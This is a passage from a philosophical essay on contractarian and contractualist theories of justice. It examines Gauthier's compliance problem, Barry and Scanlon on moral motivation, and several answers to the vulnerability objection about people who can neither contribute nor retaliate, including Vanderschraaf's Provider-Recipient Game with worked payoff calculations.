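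The charge is easiest to assess when A stands in the last field, with her reputation already established and B's work already done. Gauthier can say that she had good reason to become a person who wouldn't hide the grain, and that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. But if A now asks what she would gain by hiding the grain, the answer is 20 units. To leave the grain where it is, she has to give the agreement a weight in her deliberation that doesn't come from what she will gain by keeping the agreement, and this looks very much like a sense of obligation.

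Gauthier could reply that A acquired this sense of obligation for selfish reasons, so he has not covertly assumed anything. He would be right about where the disposition came from, but a selfish origin doesn't show that an attitude is correct. People can have selfish reasons to acquire all sorts of attitudes, including religious faith if they live among believers. So Moehler's charge seems right about the act in the field, though Gauthier may still have shown that a self-interested person should hope to stop reasoning in a purely self-interested way.

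Hampton also doubted that people could make this change if they valued cooperation only for what it produces. She thought they probably could not motivate themselves to be moral without some natural inclination to be so. But she agreed with Gauthier, against the impartial theorists, that moral and political rules must appeal to people's self-interest, to limit how far anyone may be sacrificed or exploited.

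### The person who does not care about justification

Barry's own theory answers the first two questions with the same idea, that of principles no one could reasonably reject. Anyone who wants to act on such principles has a reason to keep just rules even when nobody is watching or her power has grown. The two answers fit perfectly, mainly because Barry defined each in terms of the other. A theory would be equally consistent if it defined just rules as those that favour left-handed people and the motive for following them as a wish to favour left-handed people. Barry accepted that a theory of justice can pass this test and still be unsatisfactory.

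In 1989 Barry addressed the problem of people who lack the impartial motive by appealing to how common it is. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he cites "the virtually unanimous concurrence of the human race" in caring whether actions can be defended without simply appealing to power. He also challenged the assumption that only self-interest is rational. If Gauthier may simply assert that pursuing one's own ends is rational, Barry may assert that caring about impartial justification is equally rational. Nielsen adds that a person who gives everyone's interests equal weight need not have made any logical or factual mistake. He concedes that the same is true of the egoist, so neither side can show that the other is irrational.

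Barry's evidence supports less than he needs. Almost everyone probably wants to justify their conduct to somebody, but far fewer people want to justify it to everybody. Most people who do harm do defend it by appealing to something other than their own strength, as a slaveholder does when he quotes scripture to his neighbours. But he is not looking for a principle that the people he enslaves could not reasonably reject, and he may be satisfied once his neighbours are.

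The strength of the motive also matters. De Jasay points out that Scanlon supposes all the parties desire agreement equally, but doesn't indicate how strongly. If the desire is very strong, de Jasay argues, the parties might accept many quite different terms, and the theory would not select any of them. For real people, the more pressing worry is that the desire may be too weak. Once A has her plough, the division that gives her 50 units, B 30 and D 20 gives her 20 fewer units than she would get by leaving and 25 fewer than she would get from her new bargain with B. A person can sincerely want to be able to justify herself, but not enough to accept a loss of that size.

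By 1995 Barry openly stated that his argument presupposed a desire to live in a society whose members all freely accept its rules and major institutions. He also listed a willingness to accept reasonable objections from any quarter among the conditions for just politics, and admitted that it was perhaps the most elusive of them. Diemut Bubeck, one of the critics in Kelly, argued that Barry's agreement is workable only among people who already have the habit of restraining and justifying their conduct for moral, ethical or religious reasons. If she is right, Barry's institutions depend on families, churches and schools to produce a motive that the institutions themselves may not be able to supply.

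In his 1982 article "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", Scanlon described the moral motive as a desire to be able to justify one's actions to others. He later argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* that desires are generally not the source of people's reasons, and that people have reason to care about justifiability whether or not they want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reason to the value of persons, as human beings can assess reasons and act on them. One responds properly to this capacity by treating people according to principles that they could not reasonably reject. Those who do so live in a relation of mutual recognition with others, which Scanlon thought valuable in itself.

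On this view, the man who found the wallet has a reason to return it even if he feels no wish to. He is failing to see that reason, much as a person may fail to see that evidence counts against his favourite theory. The reason doesn't guarantee that he will act. Scanlon can therefore say that the indifferent person has a reason to be just, which Barry could not show by appealing to a widespread desire. But Scanlon must defend the claim that there are such reasons, and he didn't try to derive it from premises that a complete egoist would accept. Contractualists do not think anyone could demonstrate what is reasonable from outside morality, although some Kantians have tried to show that rational agency itself commits people to morality.

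### Must a theory of justice move everyone?

Barry thought it absurd to demand that a theory "pick people up by the scruff of the neck" and make them behave justly whatever their beliefs or inclinations. This can look like a double standard if Barry's theory need not motivate people who are indifferent to justification, but Gauthier's must motivate people who can cheat safely.

Barry's test is only whether the motive a theorist relies on supports the rules he recommends. Gauthier's theory fails it in the case of A in the last field, who has his motive in full and therefore has reason to take the grain, whereas a person who is indifferent to justification is no counterexample to Barry's theory because she lacks the motive it relies on. Gauthier also set himself the harder task of convincing people who did not already care about justice. It is fair to count each person he can't convince against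 him only because he took on that task.

Wolff questioned whether a theory of justice needs to deal with motivation at all, and called Barry's three requirements arbitrary. Nielsen goes further in thinking that the compliance problem has little theoretical interest and mostly concerns how to bring up children. He calls it a matter of goading people rather than guiding them, a distinction he takes from the philosopher W. D. Falk. A rule against slavery would be just even if no slaveholder had any motive to follow it.

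Cross defends Barry by arguing that people expect justice to have an effect, and in particular to take them beyond their self-interest. A theory that defines what is just without connecting it to anything that could motivate people would not have that effect. For Cross, this expectation is also a reason to dismiss mutual advantage, even if Gauthier is right about trustworthiness, because self-interest will motivate people to act without the help of justice.

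Nielsen seems right about the standard and Cross about its use. What A owes B can't depend on whether A feels like providing it, or A could cancel her obligations by becoming callous. But a principle that almost no one could bring themselves to follow would be a poor basis for institutions, which rely on judges, officials and taxpayers to do their part. A theory therefore has to show that its principles can motivate enough people for institutions to work, which is far fewer than everyone. Gauthier could meet this condition if Wolff is right that a mutual-advantage society can tolerate some cheating.

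A mutual-advantage theorist could therefore give up the claim that self-interest must supply the motive. Hume came close to this when he explained the origin of property by self-interest and the disapproval of theft by sympathy. People might then keep the rules out of habit or fellow feeling, while everyone's gain from the rules would still be what made them just. A would be less likely to hide the grain, but the theorist would have no answer if A had no such feelings and asked why she should keep her agreement.

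### Regret and guilt

In 2010 Nicholas Southwood raised a different objection, which he called the normativity objection. It would apply even if keeping agreements were always in people's interest. He argued that if A's reason for treating B justly is her own interest, morality has too little to do with B. Suppose that A hides the grain, B finds out, and B never works with her again. A has reason to be angry with herself for a foolish decision that lost her 20 units a year, but self-interest gives her no reason to feel guilty, because guilt is about what she did to B. If B never finds out, self-interest gives A no reason to regret hiding the grain.

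The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers three replies. One is that Gauthier builds other people's concerns into his theory, since both the Lockean proviso and the bargain take account of B. This shows that the rules protect B, but Southwood's complaint is about A's reason for following them. A factory owner who fences off dangerous machines only to lower his insurance premiums also protects his workers, but not out of concern for them.

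Another reply is that Kantians face the same objection, because they ground morality in the agent's own autonomous reason. That may be a problem for some versions of Kant's theory, but it is hard to see how it could be one for Scanlon's. On his theory, a wrongdoer has treated another person in a way that she could not justify to that person, which is the sort of thing people feel guilty about.

The best reply is in the final chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, where Gauthier describes a "liberal individual" whose moral psychology has been formed by living by mutually advantageous rules. People who grow up keeping fair agreements come to care about keeping them, and would feel guilty about cheating B. This is believable, since most people learn to be honest long before they can argue for it.

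The reply explains why A would feel guilty better than it explains why she should. If she concludes that her guilt is only a useful product of her upbringing, she may come to see it as she would a fear of heights, which generally keeps her safe but which she would be glad to lose when the ladder is secure. Her upbringing has also taught her to keep faith only with the people she cooperates with, and D has never been one of them.

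## What is owed to those who can neither contribute nor retaliate

Hume considered people in D's position in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He wanted to show that justice exists only because it is useful, so he looked for a case in which it would have no use. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could neither resist anything we did to them nor make us feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought we would be "bound by the laws of humanity to give gentle usage to these creatures", but that justice would not restrain us and they could have no rights or property.

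On Hume's account, his creatures have no claims of justice, though he did not recommend cruelty to them. If a man takes food that one of them has gathered, he may have been unkind to her, but he has not stolen it, because she never owned it.

Sugden notices that Hume seems uncomfortable with this implication. Hume wrote that European settlers in the Americas had been "tempted to imagine" that they stood in the same relation to the native peoples, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He evidently thought the settlers had acted unjustly, but Sugden finds it hard to know how he would have supported that judgement. Hume could have answered that the settlers were wrong about the facts, since the native peoples could trade with them and fight them. But then the injustice would depend on how well the victims could resist, and settlers with better weapons would have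 acted less unjustly.

Carole Pateman and Charles Mills describe patriarchy and white supremacy as contracts among the people who benefit from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern contractarians can condemn both contracts as irrational, because women and non-white people can return the benefits they receive. Beaudry, in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, points out that this answer does not work for people with severe intellectual disabilities. Evidence can correct a false belief that some group is unable to cooperate, but these people may in fact lack the abilities that contract theories require.

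Gauthier accepted this consequence, writing in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and the "congenitally handicapped and defective" all "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Peter Vallentyne's summary of Gauthier's position adds children and future generations, because they offer today's able adults nothing that those adults could not get without them. Gauthier's exclusion goes further than Hume's, since Hume excluded his creatures only from justice, while Gauthier excluded these groups from any moral constraint that comes from mutual advantage.

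### Three versions of the vulnerability objection

Vanderschraaf's version of the vulnerability objection is that justice as mutual advantage denies the vulnerable any of its advantages and is therefore "no proper account of justice at all". The argument also relies on the premise that an adequate account of justice must give the vulnerable at least some of its benefits.

Vanderschraaf counts people as vulnerable if they can't contribute to the cooperative surplus through their own efforts. His examples are infants, young children, old people with dementia, and people who are permanently and severely disabled from birth. This definition omits someone who adds 5 units to the surplus but needs 20, even though the other cooperators would have more for themselves without her. The objection that justice as mutual advantage owes the vulnerable nothing applies to her too, so the definition should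 include everyone who needs more from the surplus than they can contribute and who poses no threat if left out.

Some people are powerless only for a time. In *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Van Schoelandt gives the example of people who are asleep. They can neither work nor defend themselves, but they will wake up, and he thinks justice as mutual advantage readily explains why they keep their claims. Most children will also grow up to be able to contribute or retaliate. D is the harder case because D will never be able to do either.

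Van Schoelandt separates three complaints that critics tend to make together. The boldest is that a mutual-advantage theory cannot possibly protect the vulnerable. One possible case in which it does would refute this, and Van Schoelandt thinks Vanderschraaf's Provider-Recipient Game is such a case.

A more cautious critic objects that mutual advantage does not guarantee protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this and says that mutual-advantage theorists must argue that a guarantee is too much to demand. Whether they can depends on what the critic wants guaranteed. No theory can guarantee that people will feed D, since they may ignore the theory. But it seems reasonable to ask an account of justice to guarantee that letting D starve counts as unjust, whatever A and B gain or lose. An impartial theory can do this, while a mutual-advantage theory can't.

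The remaining objection is that the vulnerable are unlikely to be protected. This is partly an empirical question, and Van Schoelandt suggests studying what makes people vulnerable and what makes others more or less likely to include them. A society in which anyone may be badly injured at work will probably treat injured people better than one in which only a despised minority does dangerous jobs.

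Even if D is fed, a critic may still ask whether anyone owed D the food. Van Schoelandt sets this question aside but admits that some critics will object if D gets food by accident, or only because A owes it to B. The question is worth asking of the attempts to bring D into the contract.

### Insurance against disability

Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that self-interested people would include most disabled people for strategic reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that many already contribute and others could with accommodation or rehabilitation. If a ramp costs 5 units and lets someone add 15 to what the group produces, building it can benefit everyone.

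Institutions can easily hide how much people are able to contribute. In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) describe the sheltered workshops that employed disabled people in the United States, such as blind people who made brooms, often for much less than regular wages. In one set of figures they cite, workers with cognitive impairments earned about four times as much in mainstream jobs as similarly disabled people did in sheltered workshops. Critics came to see the workshops as exploitative once the law had opened ordinary workplaces to disabled people.

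Becker's argument therefore implies that the group of vulnerable people is smaller than it first appears. But the argument fails when help takes more resources than it will ever bring in. If the ramp takes 30 units to build and its user will add only 15, the producers have no reason of this kind to build it.

Becker proposed a social insurance scheme for people whom no accommodation would make productive. It would offer a dignified standard of care to anyone who needed it. Healthy producers have a selfish reason to join because they could need that care after an accident.

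The difficulty is that some people are already disabled when the scheme begins. Suppose a town has 100 inhabitants. Ninety-nine are healthy, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming disabled next year and needing 20 units of care. Insuring only these people costs each of them 0.2 units. The other inhabitant, D, will certainly need 20 units and can't pay a premium. Including D raises the total expected cost from 19.8 units to 39.8, so each healthy member pays about 0.4. This premium is still small, but the healthy members could halve it without losing any cover by setting up a scheme that excludes D.

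The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that everyone would have to agree to equal premiums without knowing their own condition, and that it is doubtful a contractarian can justify this. If none of the 100 inhabitants knew who was healthy, each would have about a 2 in 100 chance of needing care, and 0.4 units would be a fair price. But Rawls's veil of ignorance hides this information, while Gauthier's parties are well informed. A contractualist could defend equal premiums by arguing that nobody could reasonably reject them. She would then need to explain why the same argument does not cover every other kind of bad luck, or her insurance scheme would become a general egalitarianism.

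Still, the scheme would protect many people. Anyone who was healthy when she joined would stay covered after losing the ability to contribute because, as Van Schoelandt notes, justice must require insurance companies to pay out. Parents could also insure their children before knowing whether any would be disabled. This would cover many people disabled from birth, provided their parents cared enough to buy the policy. But D's parents bought no such policy, and the other inhabitants gain nothing by selling one now.

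### Trust as a contribution

Silvers and Francis look for something that D can contribute. They describe social contracting as a way of building trust, and reject the idea that it has to be a bargain in which each party has something to offer or withhold. Cooperation needs trust because people who distrust one another have to negotiate and enforce rules for everything. Almost anyone can help build it. Small children and people with severe intellectual disabilities can trust a carer, and can withdraw their trust if she doesn't deserve it.

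D's trust could benefit A and B by giving them a chance to show what they are like. Silvers and Francis suggest that there is no better way to learn whether people are willing to be fair than to watch how they keep commitments to someone who can neither reward nor punish them. Suppose B wonders whether A would hide grain in the last field. B learns more from how A treats D than from A's honesty while B is watching, because A could neglect D without suffering for it. Silvers and Francis say we would likewise avoid doing business with a man who whips his fallen carthorse.

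They connect this with *indirect reciprocity*, in which helping others earns people a reputation that leads third parties to cooperate with them. The argument is ingenious because D's powerlessness, which seemed to exclude D, becomes the reason D is useful.

Beaudry considers this the best contractarian case for including people with severe intellectual disabilities, but he doubts that both halves of the argument concern the same kind of trust. To cooperate with A, B only has to predict what A will do. In this sense, Beaudry says, he can "trust" that someone will take a purse he leaves on a busy metro platform. But D trusts a carer to have D's interests at heart. A society could have a great deal of trust based on prediction and very little of the kind D needs.

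The slaveholder who quotes scripture to his neighbours may seem perfectly reliable to them in business, because they draw the same line as he does between people who deserve fair dealing and people who don't. A's neglect of D will worry B only if B thinks D is on the same side of that line as B, or fears being moved to the other side one day. That fear is a selfish reason to care about D, but it is strong only if B can easily imagine ending up like D.

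It is also a lot to ask disabled people to trust others. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, they contribute by putting aside fears of betrayal or neglect, which creates a better climate for themselves and their carers. But someone who can't leave a bad carer may have good grounds for fear. Silvers and Francis recognise that trusting can be terrifyingly difficult for vulnerable people in untrustworthy surroundings. They also accept that people in a deep coma or persistent vegetative state presumably can't trust at all, so these people have no claim of their own under the argument.

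Silvers and Francis take seriously Nussbaum's doubt that self-interest will lead people to the same result as sympathy, and they argue that a social contract can allow for concern for others. This makes their theory more attractive, but it also means that A may include D out of concern for D, when D's contribution was supposed to be the reason.

### Standing conferred by people who care

Contractors who care about others may be able to bring them under the agreement's protection. Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, distinguishes *primary* moral standing, which requires being able to agree to mutual restraint, from *secondary* standing, which the contractors can give to others. He develops the idea mainly for animals but thinks it also works for infants.

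The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Cohen's proposal with a dog called Rosko. Rosko's owner, Bob, will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts that Rosko has moral standing. If Jane agrees and later harms Rosko, she wrongs both Bob and Rosko. Jan Narveson would count Rosko as property at most, so Jane would wrong only Bob. Cohen's proposal thus seems to give the critic a duty owed to the vulnerable individual, which insurance and trust did not.

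Julia Tanner objected in 2013 that this standing depends on what the contractors happen to care about. They may protect only certain kinds of animals, and only as long as this doesn't conflict with their narrower interests. Cohen himself suggests that we may owe nothing directly to Gila monsters, a kind of lizard, although contractors might forbid killing them because their saliva contains compounds useful for treating diabetes. A disabled person whom nobody loves could also be owed nothing directly, and might have no such use that would give contractors a reason to protect them.

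Cohen could reply that every claim in a mutual-advantage theory is contingent, since A's share also depends on what she can do for B. But A can improve her position by learning a trade or buying a plough, while D can only hope that other people's feelings don't change. Brad Hooker objects that anyone with such indirect standing matters morally only because they happen to matter to us.

Affection doesn't always give a person bargaining power either. Suppose B loves D and asks A to share the cost of feeding D. If both agree to give 10 units, A gets 50, B gets 30 and D gets 20. A would still do better than by working alone, but she can insist on the usual 60 and 40 because she knows B will feed D anyway. B then gives D 20 units and keeps 20, as much as B could have produced alone with nobody else to support. B's love for D makes it harder to walk away, because without a bargain B would have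 just 20 units for two people.

This is the exploitation of fellow feeling that Dimock feared. It also supports Eva Kittay's complaint that contract theories underestimate the needs of those who care for dependants. Cohen acknowledges that an advocate's demands may carry too little weight to give the other contractors a reason to accept them. Gauthier avoids the problem by having the parties bargain as if they cared about nobody else, but then none of them can ask for D's protection.

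### Humanity instead of justice

Insurance, trust and conferred standing are all attempts to show that mutual advantage gives D something, and Sugden thinks it is a mistake to try. Two self-interested farmers might agree to help each other with the harvest, but neither would agree to help a person who could never help in return. Sugden considers it self-evident that helping such a person is not mutually advantageous, even if a rule that includes people like D could last once it was in place.

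A Humean answer to the vulnerability objection is that people have obligations of humanity as well as of justice. On Hume's view, a father has a duty to look after his children, and sympathy is enough to explain why we blame him if he doesn't. Hume also wrote that a rich man has a moral obligation to give those in need a share of his surplus. Sugden warns against assuming that this meant only optional charity, because the law in eighteenth-century Britain required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes. Duties of humanity could therefore be as strict as the duty to repay a debt, and the law could enforce both. For Hume, they differ in what causes the feelings behind them. We feel sympathy for a starving person directly, but we see the point of repaying a rich creditor only if we first see the value of the general rule.

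Sugden adds that a sense of humanity can extend a practice that began in self-interest. In some British working-class communities before the welfare state, workers held collections for any colleague who was ill. Such a practice might start with the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute. Adding "if they can" to that rule is a small step, and it would let someone like D receive help without ever paying in. Workers who had set up this insurance might think it inhumane to refuse it to someone who couldn't join through no fault of their own.

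This reply is more believable than those that try to find a hidden benefit in helping D. Most people who look after a severely disabled relative would probably say they do it for the relative's sake. The reply also refutes the suggestion that Hume's theory permits people to treat the weak however they like.

Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, observes that a contract theory may treat excluded people kindly without treating them as free and equal. Suppose B receives 40 units as a matter of justice and D, who is excluded, receives 20 as a matter of humanity. To reduce B's share, A has to show that B has no right to it, but to reduce D's, she only has to show that she has already been generous enough.

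Sugden could answer that the law can give D a right to support, as the poor law did in practice. D could then enforce the claim in court, and what the claim was called would make little difference unless the parish was deciding whether to repeal the law. In that case, D could appeal to the taxpayers' sympathy but could not complain that they were about to take something that belonged to D. Sympathy also tends to be weakest towards people who seem foreign or inferior, and Hume's settlers threw off the restraints of humanity along with those of justice.

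### Kymlicka's verdict and Sugden's answer

Kymlicka's 1991 essay seems to go further than his earlier verdict that mutual advantage is an alternative to justice rather than an account of it. According to *The Social Contract Tradition by Will Kymlicka (Part 2)*, he argued there that Hobbesian theory is an alternative to morality, because it contradicts too many basic moral intuitions. One of these is that people have rights before any contract, whereas Hobbesians think rights exist only once the contract creates them.

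Sugden would reject the assumption behind both verdicts. He thinks Plato's question of what justice really is presupposes that a moral entity called "justice" already exists for philosophers to investigate, as the interior of Africa existed for European explorers to map. Hume used "justice" as the customary name for his three rules about property and promises, and wanted to explain why people feel bound by them. If that is what the word means, it makes no sense to object that the rules he explained aren't really justice. Sugden says he isn't sure what it would mean to be assured that a rule protecting D is a rule of justice, or why it would matter.

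This defends Hume well against the wider verdict, since a theory that recognises duties of humanity is hardly an alternative to morality. It helps Gauthier and Vanderschraaf less. Gauthier wanted to show which moral constraints a rational person should accept, and Vanderschraaf claims to say what justice is, so neither can reply that he was only explaining how people feel.

Hume's example also shows why the assurance might matter. He inferred that his creatures could have no rights or property, which goes further than classing the duty to them separately from the duty to repay a debt. If D's protection is only a matter of humanity in this sense, D has no standing to complain when it stops. Kymlicka's narrower verdict therefore seems to have some force even if the choice of word is a matter of convention.

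### Those who cannot reason about principles

Justice as impartiality covers Hume's creatures, who are rational but unable to resist stronger beings. They can object to a rule that lets those beings take their food, and their objection counts no less because they are weak. The theory has difficulty with people who can't reason about principles, even if they have powerful friends to protect them.

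Suppose that D has a severe intellectual disability and can't understand a proposed rule or compare the reasons for and against it. The contractualist agreement is between everyone in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the moral domain, and Suikkanen explains why D may not be included. To have a reason for objecting to a principle, it seems, one must be able to judge how strong that reason is and make the objection. Infants, animals and some disabled people can't do this, so critics including Nussbaum, Hooker and David Phillips have argued that contractualism can't explain our obligations to them.

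One could reply that other people care about D and can object on those grounds. This is the conferred-standing reply again, and Hooker's objection applies here too.

Scanlon's better suggestion is to imagine that such beings have *trustees*, who could reasonably reject principles on their behalf. D's trustee would object to D's starving, and as before, this objection is stronger than the producers'. B, who loved D, was a real person with a weak bargaining position and limited food. The trustee is imaginary and needs neither affection nor bargaining power, so D is protected even if nobody loves D.

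The suggestion works if D is entitled to a trustee, but it isn't obvious how Scanlon can show this. His case for caring about justification rests on people's ability to assess reasons. D lacks that ability, so the case doesn't explain why anyone should care about justifying herself to D. Beaudry reports that Nussbaum describes a "Kantian split" between reasonable and rational persons and everything else in nature. A trustee can speak for someone who isn't a reasonable and rational person, but this doesn't make her one.

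Beaudry notes that theorists often confuse the parties to a contract with its beneficiaries. Trustees help separate the two, since a person can benefit from principles she had no part in choosing. But a theorist then has to say who the beneficiaries are. If every being that can suffer has a trustee, so do hens, and their trustees will reject much of modern farming. If only human beings have trustees, the theorist needs to explain why being human matters so much. Beaudry thinks this appeal to species doesn't clearly belong to the contract tradition, which bases moral status on particular abilities. Either answer may be right, but the contractors can't reach it by agreement, because they need to know whom to represent before they start.

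Trustees may also misjudge what D needs. Beaudry warns that a theory that includes disabled people indirectly may treat their needs as the same as other contractors' needs. A trustee who asks what she would want in D's position might ask for privacy and independence, when D would be happier with constant company. It is also unclear how much she should demand for D. She can certainly object if D is starving, but it is harder to say whether she can object if D gets 20 units while others get more, when D could never notice the difference or feel slighted.

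Scanlon also responds that his theory covers only the part of morality that concerns what we owe to each other, and that a different theory may have to explain the rest. Rawls similarly did not expect justice to cover every case of right and wrong. Scanlon's response looks very much like Sugden's reply on Hume's behalf. It moves the duty to feed D into another part of morality, where Cook's complaint about kindness without equal status applies to Scanlon too.

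Cook rejects what he calls *differential inclusion*, which offers an unequal status to people who aren't fully able to make agreements. He argues instead for *permissive inclusion*, which relaxes the abilities that full members need. They would need only the ability to share goals with others. A small child who helps her father lay the table shares a goal with him, although she couldn't make a contract. Many people with severe intellectual disabilities can also share goals, and Cook would count them as equals. His proposal covers more people than a test of reasoning does, but, like the argument from trust, it seems to leave out anyone in a deep coma.

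Beaudry finds the same pattern in most revisions of contract theory. Theorists lower the threshold or add a special rule because they already believe that disabled people belong to society and deserve its concern, a belief the contract doesn't explain. He would keep contract theory for the relationships it suits and treat a community's relationship with its most severely disabled members as one of care or guardianship. He admits that he would then need a principled way to decide between claims that arise in different relationships. A town that must spend its last 20 units on either D's care or repairs to A's barn needs to compare the two claims directly. Scanlon's appeal to trustees has difficulties, but it at least makes that comparison possible.

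## Whether self-interested people would sustain aid to the vulnerable

The arguments from insurance, trust and affection all appeal to some benefit that A and B get from helping D. Vanderschraaf instead kept the assumption that D contributes nothing and asked whether self-interested people could keep up a practice in which a producer who neglects D ends up worse off than one who helps. He modeled this practice as the Provider-Recipient Game in the 2011 article and again in *Strategic Justice*.

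### How the game works

The game has many rounds, with no fixed end. In each round, every player meets one other player, and partners change from round to round. As Eriksson describes the game, chance decides who plays which role:

- A *provider* produces a good and decides how much of it to offer her partner.
- An *active recipient* produces nothing in that round but can accept or reject the offer. Rejecting it destroys the good, so neither partner gets anything.
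- An *inactive recipient* can do nothing and gets whatever the provider chooses to give.

Game theorists call the meeting with an active recipient an ultimatum game and the meeting with an inactive recipient a dictator game. Healthy people move among all three roles. Someone who falls ill is inactive until she recovers, but D is inactive in every round.

In the game, being unable to contribute is different from being unable to retaliate. If a man never produced anything but could always destroy the good, a power D lacks, he would be an active recipient for life and providers would have to offer him something.

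A selfish provider who thinks only about the current round will give D nothing. Vanderschraaf's rule gives her a reason to consider later rounds. Everyone starts out innocent. A provider must offer an innocent partner half of her good, and becomes guilty if she offers less. Providers give nothing to guilty partners. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one. Since D never has anything to share, D never becomes guilty, and the rule always entitles D to half.

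### When sharing pays

Eriksson reports that if everyone spends some time in each role, everyone does better when providers share with all recipients than when they share only with active ones. To see how, suppose that a good of size *x* is worth √*x* to the person who gets it. A good of size 1 is then worth 1 and half of it about 0.707, just as the first half of a meal matters more to a hungry person than the second.

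Suppose that A is a provider with an inactive partner in one round and is inactive herself in another. If providers give inactive people nothing, she gets 1 in the first round and 0 in the second, for a total of 1. If providers share half, she gets 0.707 in each round, for a total of 1.414. Like insurance, sharing lowers her payoff in good rounds and raises it in bad ones. Giving half lowers her payoff by 0.293 and receiving half raises it by 0.707, so she gains overall as long as she gives fewer than about 2.4 times for every time she receives.

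Vanderschraaf also considered a harder case, in which A's partner is inactive whenever A is the provider. According to Eriksson, he found that A still benefits from a rule of sharing with everyone if she is inactive more than 29.29% of the time. Eriksson doesn't show how the figure was derived. The reconstruction below gives the same figure using the square root and the assumption that A is a provider whenever she is active, though Vanderschraaf may have calculated it differently. Let λ be the fraction of rounds in which A is inactive.

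- If providers share with everyone, A gets √½ ≈ 0.707 in every round.
- If providers give inactive people nothing, A gets 1 when she is active and 0 when she is not, which averages 1 − λ.

Sharing is better for A when √½ > 1 − λ, and therefore when λ > 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.2929.

The threshold depends on how quickly additional goods lose value. If half a good were worth half as much as a whole one, sharing would benefit A only if she were inactive more than half the time. The case is also unusually unfavourable to sharing, because A gives in every active round and her partners cannot reject a bad offer.

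### Why A does not keep everything

A may prefer living under the sharing rule to living without it, but prefer even more to keep her own goods while everyone else shares. This is the compliance problem again, which Vanderschraaf answers by distinguishing guilt from innocence.

Suppose A is inactive 40 per cent of the time and all her partners are inactive. If she keeps a whole good instead of sharing it, she gains 0.293 in that round. But she is now guilty, so she will get nothing whenever she is inactive. She can still keep everything she produces, because her partners can't reject her offers, but her average falls by 0.107 a round, from 0.707 to 0.6. Three more rounds are therefore enough on average to cancel the gain. Most people would lose more, because some of their partners would be active and would reject their offers.

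So A has a selfish reason to share with D. Although D can't punish her for refusing, other people will. The threat doesn't work on everyone. If A were inactive only 10 per cent of the time and still met only inactive partners, she would average 0.9 as a guilty person and 0.707 as an innocent one, so she would do better to break the rule.

Punishing people can also leave the punisher worse off. A provider who gives a guilty partner nothing saves half a good, but an active recipient who rejects half a good from a guilty provider goes without it. The threat to reject it is credible only if the recipient would lose something later by accepting, or if people are angry enough to reject it anyway.

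Despite these limits, the model answers the boldest version of the vulnerability objection. In the model's society, self-interested people help someone who will never help them, and many of them would be worse off if they stopped while the others continued.

### A rule that leaves D out

Eriksson accepts that result but objects that the model compares too few rules. Besides sharing with all inactive people or with none of them, providers could share with everyone except the permanently inactive.

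Suppose again that A is inactive 40 per cent of the time and always meets inactive partners when she is a provider. One in ten of these partners is permanently inactive. If providers exclude only those people, A gets

0.6 × (0.9 × 0.707 + 0.1 × 1) + 0.4 × 0.707 ≈ 0.725.

| Whom providers share with | A's average per round |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.707 |
| Everyone except the permanently inactive | 0.725 |
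| Active recipients only | 0.6 |

A gains only about 0.018 by excluding D, but she would still have a reason to do it if the numbers were different. Exclusion saves her 0.293 whenever she meets a permanently inactive partner, and she loses nothing by it, because she has already been a provider and so can't be someone who is inactive all her life. However often A herself is inactive, she does better under a rule that covers her own bad rounds and leaves D out.

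For this reason, Eriksson thinks the 0.2929 threshold concerns the wrong person. It is how often a contributor must be inactive to benefit from general sharing, whereas the vulnerability objection is about why others would share with people who are inactive nearly all the time. If contributors excluded only the permanently inactive, most children and people with temporary illnesses would keep their share, but people with severe disabilities from birth would get nothing.

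Sugden captures the essential idea in a simpler model based on the workers' collections for sick colleagues. In each round, one randomly chosen worker is sick, and the others contribute if he is in good standing. A worker loses his good standing if he fails to contribute when he should, and regains it the next time he contributes as required. Sugden adds people who can never contribute but always count as in good standing. He finds that the rule of contributing to everyone in good standing can be a convention if there are not too many of these people.

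Suppose 20 workers take up a collection whenever one of them is sick, and two of them can never contribute. Each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick worker. Over 20 collections, a contributor can expect to be sick once, receiving 51 and paying 19, for a net gain of 32. If the collection excluded the two, he would pay only 17 and gain 34. Contributors would still do better than with no collection if up to 12 of the 20 could not contribute, but excluding even one non-contributor would always save them money.

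Eriksson asks whether the permanently vulnerable might give contributors something not counted in these payoffs. One suggestion is love. She replies that D's food would then depend on making a provider feel loved, and that a provider who could mistreat D without losing his own share would have an unhealthy amount of power over D. Another suggestion is that D contributes by obeying the law. But Vanderschraaf himself notes that people who could do little damage by breaking the law offer little by obeying it. Contributors might also count D as a member whom they leave in peace but owe no resources. They would lose nothing by doing so, but D would still starve.

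### If nobody knows who will recover

Contributors can exclude D only if they can tell that D will never be a provider. If they can't, Eriksson says, they must either share with all inactive people or with none. In the example, sharing with all of them gives A 0.707 instead of 0.6, so A has a selfish reason to support a rule that also feeds D.

This works only if there are not too many permanently inactive people. If contributors are otherwise alike, they give as often as they receive among themselves. By the square-root calculation, they can give up to about 2.4 times for every time they receive and still do better than if they shared with no inactive people. Sharing with everyone therefore remains better as long as fewer than about 59 per cent of the inactive people they meet are permanently inactive.

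Imperfect knowledge could also protect D. Suppose a doctor can identify everyone who will never recover but sometimes gives up on a patient who would have. If he makes that mistake about A, she goes hungry. On the figures in the table, A no longer gains from excluding the people he gives up on if he misjudges more than about 14 per cent of temporarily inactive people. She also doesn't gain from exclusion if examining everyone leaves her worse off by more than 0.018 a round.

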